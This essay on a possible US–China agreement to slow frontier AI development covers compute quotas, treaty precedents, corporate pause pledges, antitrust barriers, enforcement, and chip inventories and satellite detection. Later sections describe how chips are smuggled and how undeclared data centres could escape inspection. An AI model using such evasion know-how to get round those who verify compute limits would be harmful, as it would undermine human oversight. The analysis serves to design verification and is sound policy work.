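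Stricter limits make hidden chips more valuable. Suppose each side could conceal 50,000 chips. After a cut by half, the hidden chips would raise the trailing developer's speed from 24 to 33, and the leader's only from 71 to 75. Under a full freeze, they would raise either side's speed from 0 to 24 while its rival stayed at 0. A freeze is the simplest rule to state and leaves the capability gap unchanged, but it therefore requires a more accurate count of chips than a modest cut does.

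### The Washington Naval Treaty

The best-known attempt to set unequal quotas concerned battleships. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all struggled to pay for their naval building programmes, and Japan's navy took about a third of its government's budget. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the three countries scrap 66 ships, some still under construction, and build almost no new ones for ten years.

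They signed a treaty with France and Italy the following February. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio among the three largest navies was 5:5:3.

Japan's naval planners had wanted 70% of the American total, which they thought was the least they needed to defeat a fleet that had crossed the Pacific. The treaty gave them 60%. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams, so Hughes knew that the Japanese delegation had permission to settle for that figure. Its leader, Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo, understood that Japan would do worse in an unlimited race against a much larger economy. In return for accepting 60%, Japan kept its new battleship *Mutsu*, and the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in places such as the Philippines,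 Guam and Hong Kong. This promise made the lower limit easier to accept, because an American fleet without a strong base nearby would be less of a threat.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ended the battleship race for more than a decade without inspectors. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. But the treaty limited only the size and guns of cruisers, not their number, so the navies competed in cruisers instead. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed that gap. It allowed Japan about 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines. Many Japanese officers still found this humiliating, and in November 1930 a nationalist shot Hamaguchi Osachi, the prime minister who had accepted the treaty.

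Officers who opposed the ratio gradually took control of the Japanese navy. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, which made a conflict with the United States more likely. For years the US had built fewer ships than its quota allowed, so Japan's actual ratio was above 60%, but in March 1934 Congress voted to build up to the limits. Later that year Japan demanded equality. The United States and Britain refused, and in December Japan gave the required two years' notice to end the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

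Japan accepted a smaller quota than the United States in the Washington Naval Treaty because it expected to do worse without a treaty and received a security promise in return. It left when its leaders would no longer accept a smaller quota. A chip ratio of 9 to 1 would be far more lopsided than the treaty's 5 to 3, and China's willingness to sign might depend on whether its leaders expected their own chip industry to close the gap. The treaty also limited battleships but not the number of cruisers, so navies competed to build cruisers. A cap on pretraining alone would similarly push AI developers towards reinforcement learning.

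### What each side wants from the other

Terms that attract the trailing side tend to alarm the leader. According to the LessWrong post on slower releases, Chinese developers would be more likely to join if the agreement preserved their chances of catching up. In its policy paper, Anthropic urges the United States "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". Washington would welcome a freeze that locks in the American lead, but Beijing might reject it for that reason.

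Gan's payoff values suggest that both developers could still accept a wide range of agreements. Suppose a race would give the leader 60% of control and, as before, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause and 40% if both race. The leader then does better under any agreement that leaves it at least 15% of control, and the trailing developer under any that leaves it at least about 2%. If a race carried only a 20% risk, the leader would need 34% and the trailing developer 16%. Each side would still seek a larger share, and a party that settled for very little would have a strong reason to cheat. With 2% of control, the trailing developer would get a payoff of about 0.8 from complying and 3.2 from a successful secret advance.

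Stafford and Trager explain why paying the trailing state to accept less may not work. If the leader pays in instalments, it has no reason to continue once it is too far ahead for the trailing state to threaten it. If it pays everything at once, the trailing state can take the money and resume racing. Sharing technology avoids both problems in their model, because the trailing state keeps enough knowledge to re-enter the race if the leader stops sharing. They also find that technology-sharing deals can survive imperfect monitoring.

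The gap between developers at which a deal is possible depends on the stakes. When early AI advances bring only small benefits, a leader can persuade a rival that is far enough behind not to compete. When both the early benefits and the rewards of finishing first are large, the rival has to be close enough to force the leader to bargain. Stafford and Trager compare such deals to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to pursue them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. They note that only nine of the roughly 40 countries able to build nuclear weapons have done so, though they accept that alliances also contributed to this restraint. Critics reply that civilian help has spread knowledge useful for weapons.

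The same danger is greater in AI, because sharing algorithms would speed up the trailing developer's research and shorten its catch-up time. A leader would lose less by sharing safety methods, finished applications or access to data centres for permitted uses, which Scher and colleagues suggest as a reward for joining. But these might do little to preserve the trailing developer's threat to resume racing, which gives the leader a reason to comply in Stafford and Trager's model. In a mutual pause, the threat depends less on sharing because the leader has stopped advancing too.

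### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei favours a limit that might avoid much of this bargaining. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Amodei argued in his first essay that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the US lead. His second essay adds that this lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

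How much of the lead the limit would use up depends on how much it slows research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled a 60 to 90 day wait that began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. In the model, the median delay was about two months for the full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, with wide ranges around both. The second delay is substantial compared with a raw lead of 4 to 8 months, although Chinese developers who learn from American models would also slow down.

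Even if the leader stays ahead, its rival needs less time to catch up as the gap shrinks. Gan simulated a similar rule, in which only the leader had to use older models for research. The shortest catch-up time during the simulation was 3.9 months, compared with 9.9 months in a full-speed race. Ignoring the rival, the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe fell from 75% to 68%. But the global chance of catastrophe rose from 80% to 87%, because the rule slowed the leader most in the late stages, when models were most dangerous and the rival could draw close.

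Those global figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If it doesn't, the rule lowers the global chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 99% to 97%. Fixed shares of compute did much better under the first assumption. With 5% of the leader's compute for capability research and 25% for safety, the chance of catastrophe fell to 41%, though the shortest catch-up time was still only 4.5 months.

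The AI Futures Project prefers to slow development late, because more capable models can do more useful safety research. Gan's result shows that late delays are dangerous when one country keeps racing, but it is consistent with this preference if both countries slow down. Amodei's claim is therefore strongest when the waiting period is short or China also observes it, and weaker when the period is long and binds only American companies.

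A short wait, however, may achieve little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days wholly inadequate and assumes, for illustration, that only six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capability. Even if each wait delayed the next generation by the full 14 days, the six waits would add 84 days. Lifland expects the 14-day wait, if maintained throughout, to delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively.

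A joint waiting period might burden the two sides unequally. A developer six months behind could, if it had access, use a six-month-old American model that was as good as its own newest one and had already completed the waiting period.

Amodei would also keep export controls, which could win back some time. In Gan's simulation, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the trailing country's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. But China could well ask for looser controls in exchange for joining.

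### Two complete proposals

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, drafted a full treaty. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would remain unrestricted. The upper limit is low enough to rule out training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could continue to run existing models.

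Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. The treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars, because better algorithms would otherwise steadily weaken the compute limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, and the halt could last for decades.

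The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026 as part of its *AI 2040* scenario, allows much more development. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. Scaling continues in audited data centres until 2035, when models reach the level of top human experts. Development then pauses until 2040. Plan A makes all AI research public, which helps inspectors and reduces what a company can gain from new capability research. The plan also gives each side a way to destroy the other's compute, because unused chips could allow very fast progress if the deal collapsed.

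The two proposals differ mainly over how safely anyone can approach dangerous capabilities. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can predict which training run will produce them, so governments should halt training well before that point. They also doubt that early human-level AI would be trustworthy or capable enough to solve the safety problem. Plan A would allow more danger before 2035 so that researchers can study stronger models and use them for safety work.

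The two proposals also differ on algorithmic research, which one bans and the other publishes. A ban keeps a breakthrough from spreading, but inspectors must monitor thousands or tens of thousands of researchers through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Research is easier to monitor when it is published, but any covert project could then read the results.

Both deals would require large concessions from the leader. Scher and colleagues admit that a halt would give up the American technological lead, since the same run limit applies to everyone. Under Plan A, American companies would publish their algorithmic secrets, a step the AI Futures Project recommends only within an international deal. How much they would lose by this depends on whether Chinese companies would have stolen the secrets anyway. The group considers other options besides Plan A acceptable. In December 2026 Lifland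 wrote that governments should pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate either deal.

### Counting a general-purpose technology

Critics can object that quotas work for warships but do not suit AI. A battleship has one main purpose, but a chip can help design a weapon, train a better model or answer a patient's questions, so a cap on chips would also limit medicine, science and ordinary business. On the military side, Stafford and Trager point out that extra nuclear warheads lose value once a country can destroy its enemy, which gives it a reason to stop building. More AI capability may remain useful at every level, and a breakthrough could bring increasing returns. Japanese planners could argue that 70% of the American fleet was enough for defence, but it is much harder to name a share of the world's compute that would be enough.

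States agreed to permit nuclear reactors and restrict nuclear weapons, even though the two share materials and knowledge. An AI agreement could likewise limit dangerous uses of chips instead of their total number. The halt proposal does this by allowing inference on existing models, and the AI Futures Project's 70% minimum would direct most compute to customers. Neither would require deciding how many chips a country needs for its hospitals. A general cap on chips would also restrict harmless uses, but that might be acceptable for a short period or if inspectors could not tell harmless uses from dangerous ones.

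This reply is weaker once trained models can do AI research. Scher and colleagues designed their limits mainly around training, and they warn that if AI could automate much of AI development, inference would need controls too, with more intrusive checks.

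## Binding companies and governments to the agreement

Once the parties have chosen limits, each needs a reason to keep to them even when it would gain from breaking them. A commitment can take five forms, listed roughly from weakest to strongest. The speeds are judgments based on how courts and governments usually work.

| Form | Who can enforce it | How fast | What a violator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
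| Public pledge | Nobody, though staff, customers and investors can object | No fixed time | Reputation, and perhaps some staff |
| Pledge conditional on others | Rivals, by ending their own restraint | As soon as they learn of the breach | Its rivals' restraint |
| Contract with penalties | A court or arbitrator, if another party sues | Weeks for an emergency order, years for damages | The agreed sum, if the contract is lawful |
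| Domestic law | Regulators, prosecutors and courts | Days to months | Fines, or permission to train or sell models |
| Treaty | The other governments | Days to suspend it, months or years to settle a dispute | Whatever the others can withhold, such as trade |

A treaty comes last because it can bind a government, although a company has more to fear from the law of its own country.

How quickly a penalty comes matters as much as its size. In Gan's model, a company with as much compute as the leader closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months. A court that awarded damages two years after a breach would punish the violator long after it had taken the lead. A court could issue an emergency order in time, but the complying company would need good evidence of the breach within weeks.

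### Pledges that depend on what rivals do

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The pledge could end a race, but OpenAI's help might speed up the leader. The pledge also applies only when OpenAI is behind, and OpenAI decides whether the rival is careful enough to deserve assistance.

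In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute, a research body within Anthropic, made a different offer in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*: "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" (quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*). The offer applies only if systems for verifying a slowdown exist and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably slow down too. The institute promised to help build those systems.

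"We expect" makes this a forecast of Anthropic's behaviour, which is weaker than a promise. The sentence also leaves open how much Anthropic would slow, for how long, and which developers count as near the frontier. The institute recognised part of the problem. A credible pause, it wrote, must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

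Conditional pledges can also leave everyone waiting. If two companies each promise to slow down once the other has done so, both can race indefinitely without breaking their word. They need a common starting date and an agreed test of compliance, which a contract or a regulator could supply.

On 6 December, Amodei wrote that neither Anthropic nor the US industry should pause unilaterally, but that they should join "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He put the chances of such a pause at "very low" but added that "we should try", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026).

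A month earlier Amodei had called a pause infeasible and undesirable. The two statements are compatible if his main objection is that authoritarian states would get ahead, because a pause that included China would remove that objection. But under the December position, a pause by OpenAI alone would not be enough for Anthropic to join. He thought a looser global slowdown was more realistic, in which regulation would slow companies in democracies while chip controls, action against distillation and better laboratory security would slow China. Beijing might also restrain its own developers for political reasons. Most of this would need no agreement with China, so neither country would have an enforceable promise from the other.

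### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules that requires stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic wrote that the safety levels in the first version "implicitly [require] us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The promise did not depend on what competitors did.

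Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The new version separates the safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what others do from the stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

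Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND had judged the highest standard of protection against model theft "currently not possible".

The July 2026 version, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, contains two promises to delay development that depend on competitors:

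| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |

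Neither promise covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, which is where a mutual slowdown would be most useful. Anthropic itself would also judge the evidence, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also treats this threshold as met if it observes or expects AI to double the pace of progress. It told investors in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold on the basis of what it expected from future models. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) also reported that the company had activated part of the policy. But Anthropic's promise to delay when it is a clear leader still requires evidence that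 no competitor is close, which would be hard to show while several companies release models of similar strength.

No outsider can hold Anthropic to the policy. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting a trust set up to oversee the company's mission. An outside firm reviews compliance with the main procedures about once a year. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the rewrite by someone who took "significant responsibility" for it, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might. That answers the charge of bad faith, but it also means a rival could never have relied on the original promise.

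Anthropic can still delay a release when its policy doesn't require one. On 30 November it postponed its next model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Amodei said that he could extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news, so investors may tolerate short delays. Their reaction is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a long halt to research, which would threaten future products.

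### Why a joint pause may break antitrust law

A contract would give each company something to enforce, but American courts will not enforce an agreement that violates antitrust law. Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains why a joint pause might do so. A court would consider three points:

1. **Whether the companies made an agreement.** Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". A company that slows on its own has agreed to nothing.
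2. **Whether the agreement restricts output.** Rivals that promise not to develop or release products are limiting supply, much as a cartel does. Courts usually treat such a promise as illegal per se, which means that they condemn it without hearing its justification.
3. **Whether safety can justify it.** A court might instead apply the rule of reason and weigh the benefits to competition against the harms. Safety may still not count. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence.

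A court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of a lawsuit. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

The legal risk rises with the strength of the commitment. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others then pause work on similar models. Purely voluntary pauses carry little risk, a formal agreement carries the most, and separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor fall in between. Even with separate contracts, one company's failed test would restrict another's output. Notification duties, inspections and penalties make a pause more credible,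 but they are evidence that the companies made an agreement.

Even in a lawful contract, the parties could not set whatever penalty they liked. American courts generally enforce an agreed sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the harm, and the harm from losing a lead in AI would be very hard to estimate.

### Exemptions, guidance and government orders

In September, Amodei asked the US government for an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Europe has no authority companies could ask for a waiver, so a US waiver might not protect them there.

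Congress has granted narrow antitrust exemptions before. Lawfare suggested modelling an AI safety exemption on the one for companies that share information about cybersecurity threats. That would help AI developers exchange warnings and test results, but an agreement to withhold products would need a much broader exemption.

Most of the antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The Chamber is a business lobby and its contributors are not a representative sample, but their caution suggests that a broad exemption would meet resistance.

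Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can issue a similar advisory opinion. Neither prevents customers or state attorneys general from suing. According to the Mercatus Center, the two agencies opened a joint inquiry in February 2026 into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. The Chamber's contributors were still asking for guidance in November.

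If a law required every developer to stop at a specified capability, each company would stop to comply with the law and would need no agreement with its rivals. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. Companies may lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has held that the Sherman Act does not forbid joint petitions to government.

Informal approval from officials does not give the same protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known of their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that tacit approval gave them no immunity. Companies that agreed on a pause at the White House would face the same problem unless a statute authorised the agreement.

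Altman thinks companies can begin without an antitrust exemption or legislation. According to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly. Altman is probably right about steps like this, which a company can take alone. But they do not assure a rival that OpenAI will slow down, and an exchange of promises that did would bring back the antitrust problem.

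Public conditional offers may carry some legal risk too. In 2006 the FTC accused the advertising company Valassis of inviting collusion, after it announced on a call with analysts that it would stop undercutting its main rival if the rival reciprocated. Valassis settled. The FTC might treat an offer about safety differently from one about prices, but both propose that a company hold back if its rival does the same.

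Nine days after Amodei's September essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit over the alleged slowdown. The plaintiffs claimed that coordination between the companies could harm paying subscribers. The suit shows how quickly talk of coordination can lead to litigation, though it does not establish that the companies agreed to anything.

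### What the White House accord requires

According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the accord of 29 September 2026 commits its six signatories to four layers of oversight for advanced AI, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by company boards. Amodei wrote that the accord also advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators.

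Outsiders could verify some of this, such as whether a company has an external auditor, and the signatories' December pledge gives them a date to check. How useful the audits are to rivals depends on what auditors are allowed to see and publish.

The accord does not limit the pace of development, so a company could comply by documenting its controls carefully while training models as fast as its chips allowed. Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules, so a violator would risk little beyond embarrassment and the president's displeasure. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Legal force would strengthen the audits, and auditors with access to each company could later check compliance with a speed limit, but officials would still have to write that limit.

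### What domestic law could enforce

The US government already has some control over the release of models. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine top models up to 30 days before release. The White House had until 1 August to develop a safety framework, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but a Lawfare analysis in October described the result as a licensing system in practice.

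On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to the same analysis. A company that broke a slowdown agreement could therefore lose sales within days. Controls on exports and releases would do less to stop it from training its next model domestically, and inspectors would have to discover that breach before there was a product to block.

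Secrecy would make testing less reassuring to rivals, because a company that cannot see what officials require of its competitor has little reason to treat their approval as proof of restraint. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Courts could restrict the training of a model as well as its release if Congress provided the legal grounds. Anthropic circulated a draft bill, published by Politico in October, under which the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web. Many breaches of a slowdown would not meet that standard. For example, a company might train a model at twice the agreed speed without anyone being able to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. To enforce a slowdown, a regulator would need the power to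 act on a breach without proving such a risk.

Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Amodei's November essay outlined stronger legislation, with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of self-improvement, and rules to pace frontier development. Later that month Anthropic urged the federal government to provide for pauses in training, Johnson reported. Sanders wanted Congress to impose a pause outright. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

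State law can make a company's promises somewhat more enforceable. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If two companies put matching limits in their frameworks, California could in principle enforce both. However, a company can amend its framework, and a $1 million fine would be trivial compared with the cost of a large training run. A court might also infer from the matching limits that the companies had an agreement.

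### Binding two governments

A government can use domestic law to enforce the agreement against its companies, but that law does not protect its treaty partner if the government itself cheats. If leaders ordered a national programme to continue its research secretly, the regulator responsible for stopping it would answer to those same leaders. The United States and China would therefore each need some evidence of the other's compliance from sources besides its officials.

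An agreement's legal form affects how long it lasts. A US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. An executive agreement avoids that vote and can take effect sooner, but a later president can abandon it more easily. Requiring notice before withdrawal gives the other side time to prepare. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months. Three months would be a short time for the other side to restart a large research programme, and even a longer period would help only if the departing country stayed under inspection until the notice period ended.

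No court can force either government to comply, so the main penalty for breaking the agreement is what the other government can withhold. Each can also threaten to restart its own research. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Altman has proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, with access to frontier models and markets as leverage. Critics feared that certification would entrench the largest companies, which can most easily afford it.

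Amodei wants Washington to keep its chip controls whether or not there is a deal, which would make market access weak leverage over China. The United States could create leverage by selling China a limited number of chips each year and stopping deliveries after a breach. But China would keep the chips already delivered, which could help it catch up sooner.

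## Counting the chips and looking for hidden ones

Inspectors can enforce a limit on compute only for the chips they know about, so both sides need an inventory before they can check how anyone uses the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into three tasks: tracking new chips from the factory, finding chips that already exist, and preventing misuse of the chips under inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for existing chips to fail first, because small sites are hard to find and better algorithms make dangerous work possible at smaller sites.

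### Building the inventory

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe an inventory that needs no new technology, only access. With suppliers' records added, it would work like this:

1. Chip makers and sellers hand over production and sales records that identify each AI chip and its buyer.
2. Owners declare how many chips they have, of which type and in which building. They update a shared registry whenever they move or sell one.
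3. Inspectors visit the declared buildings and look for a random sample of the listed chips. Cameras and perimeter controls then guard against removal between visits.
4. Registry staff compare the two sets of records. Chips sold, minus chips declared and chips shown to be scrapped, gives the number missing.
5. Inspectors investigate the difference through customs records, interviews and surprise visits. They put any chips they find under monitoring or dismantle them.

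The physical count and the comparison of records can each detect evasion that the other would miss. If a state bought chips openly and left them off its declaration, the sellers' records would reveal the gap. To hide the chips, it would have to declare them in one place and keep them in another, and a spot check might then find empty racks. If 1% of the declared chips were missing, a random check of 300 would find at least one absent chip 95% of the time. If only 0.25% were missing, inspectors would need to check about 1,200 for the same chance. These samples are small relative to a stock of millions, but the odds hold only if inspectors choose which chips to check and nobody can move chips ahead of a visit. Inspectors would still have to judge whether an absent chip was a violation or a clerical error.

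Matching records can show that chips are missing without showing where they are, as happened with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia's own catalogue of the company's sites listed only about 86,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) includes the missing 50,000 among alleged diversions to China but says it is possible that none of them went there.

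Chips are easier to count if they are in few places. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving AI chips into a small number of facilities without changing who owns them. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is already in large data centres that owners could declare.

### Which chips leave a trail

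New chips are the easiest to track because so few firms can make them. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that fabricate the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could therefore follow each chip through fabrication, testing and packaging to a declared data centre. If a factory refused inspection, suppliers could withhold the equipment it needs.

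Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory able to make such chips today would be too large and complex to keep secret. If they are right and tracking works, a hidden stock could not grow after the agreement starts, and it would shrink as chips failed.

Existing chips are harder to trace. Using public sources, Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's separate catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, about 5% of the total. They treat this as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

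An agreement would give inspectors private records that Epoch AI never saw. American law could reach some of these records even if they were held abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* and put the share operated by American companies at 48%. This legal reach would help inspectors count chips in third countries, but much less in China.

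Older chips are hard to count because nobody kept a central register when they were new. Owners have since resold some and scrapped others, often without records an inspector could trust. Smuggled chips have sales records, but these name the wrong buyer. For Chinese-made chips, the party under inspection holds the production records. Huawei's output is tiny next to Nvidia's by the estimate Anthropic cites, but the United States could not verify that without visiting Chinese factories or comparing their claimed output with the machines and memory they had bought.

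Most proposals do not count consumer hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that an H100 costs about $40,000, so an ordinary laptop or phone cannot contain one, and that delays and limited memory make hundreds of small chips a poor substitute. Koopmanschap and Barten also exclude consumer chips, but warn that training methods that need less communication between chips could eventually make this unsafe.

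### Smuggling as a test of chip tracking

The United States already attempts something like an inventory of one country's chips through its export controls. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, collected reports of sellers who used foreign shell companies and relabelled shipments as tea or toys. One broker handled servers with 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. The order was big enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia, but Epoch AI still lists it as a diversion. A single visit provides weaker evidence than cameras that remain in place.

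Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations alleged were diverted by the end of 2025, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to get a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of illicit sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The last row of this table shows Epoch AI's combined estimate, and all figures are in H100-equivalents. The estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI and the newsletter ChinaTalk both relied partly on the CNAS model.

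| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Total through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Total through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The median of 660,000 is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. Much of the uncertainty comes from the share of chip smuggling that investigators detect, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI used a central value of 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

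A loss of 3% would be a poor result for a slowdown agreement, but export controls are a harsh comparison because they operated without a registry or routine inspections inside China, where reselling the chips is legal. Under an agreement, the Chinese government would have to help find smuggled chips. The smuggled chips also went to many buyers, and a covert project would have to gather them without anyone noticing. However, no government organised the smuggling, and a state that planned to cheat could use its own companies, customs service and intelligence agencies.

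### Looking for sites that nobody declared

Satellites can search for undeclared data centres without permission from the country below. Analysts look less at the building than at its cooling equipment, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about one megawatt (MW) for every 1,000 H100-equivalents and explain how the visible signs fade as sites become smaller:

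| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite can see | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of 2,000 square metres | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

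The 10 MW boundary comes mainly from one image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Four is a very small sample, and an intelligence agency may do better, but nobody had tried to hide any of these sites. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think outsiders could rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

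Infrared images can reveal waste heat, but factories and bakeries also give off heat. Each thermal pixel from the Landsat 8 satellite is about 100 metres across, while the commercial HotSat-2 can distinguish details of 3.5 metres by day or night. Aircraft and drones can get closer and look from the side, but the other country can bar them from its airspace.

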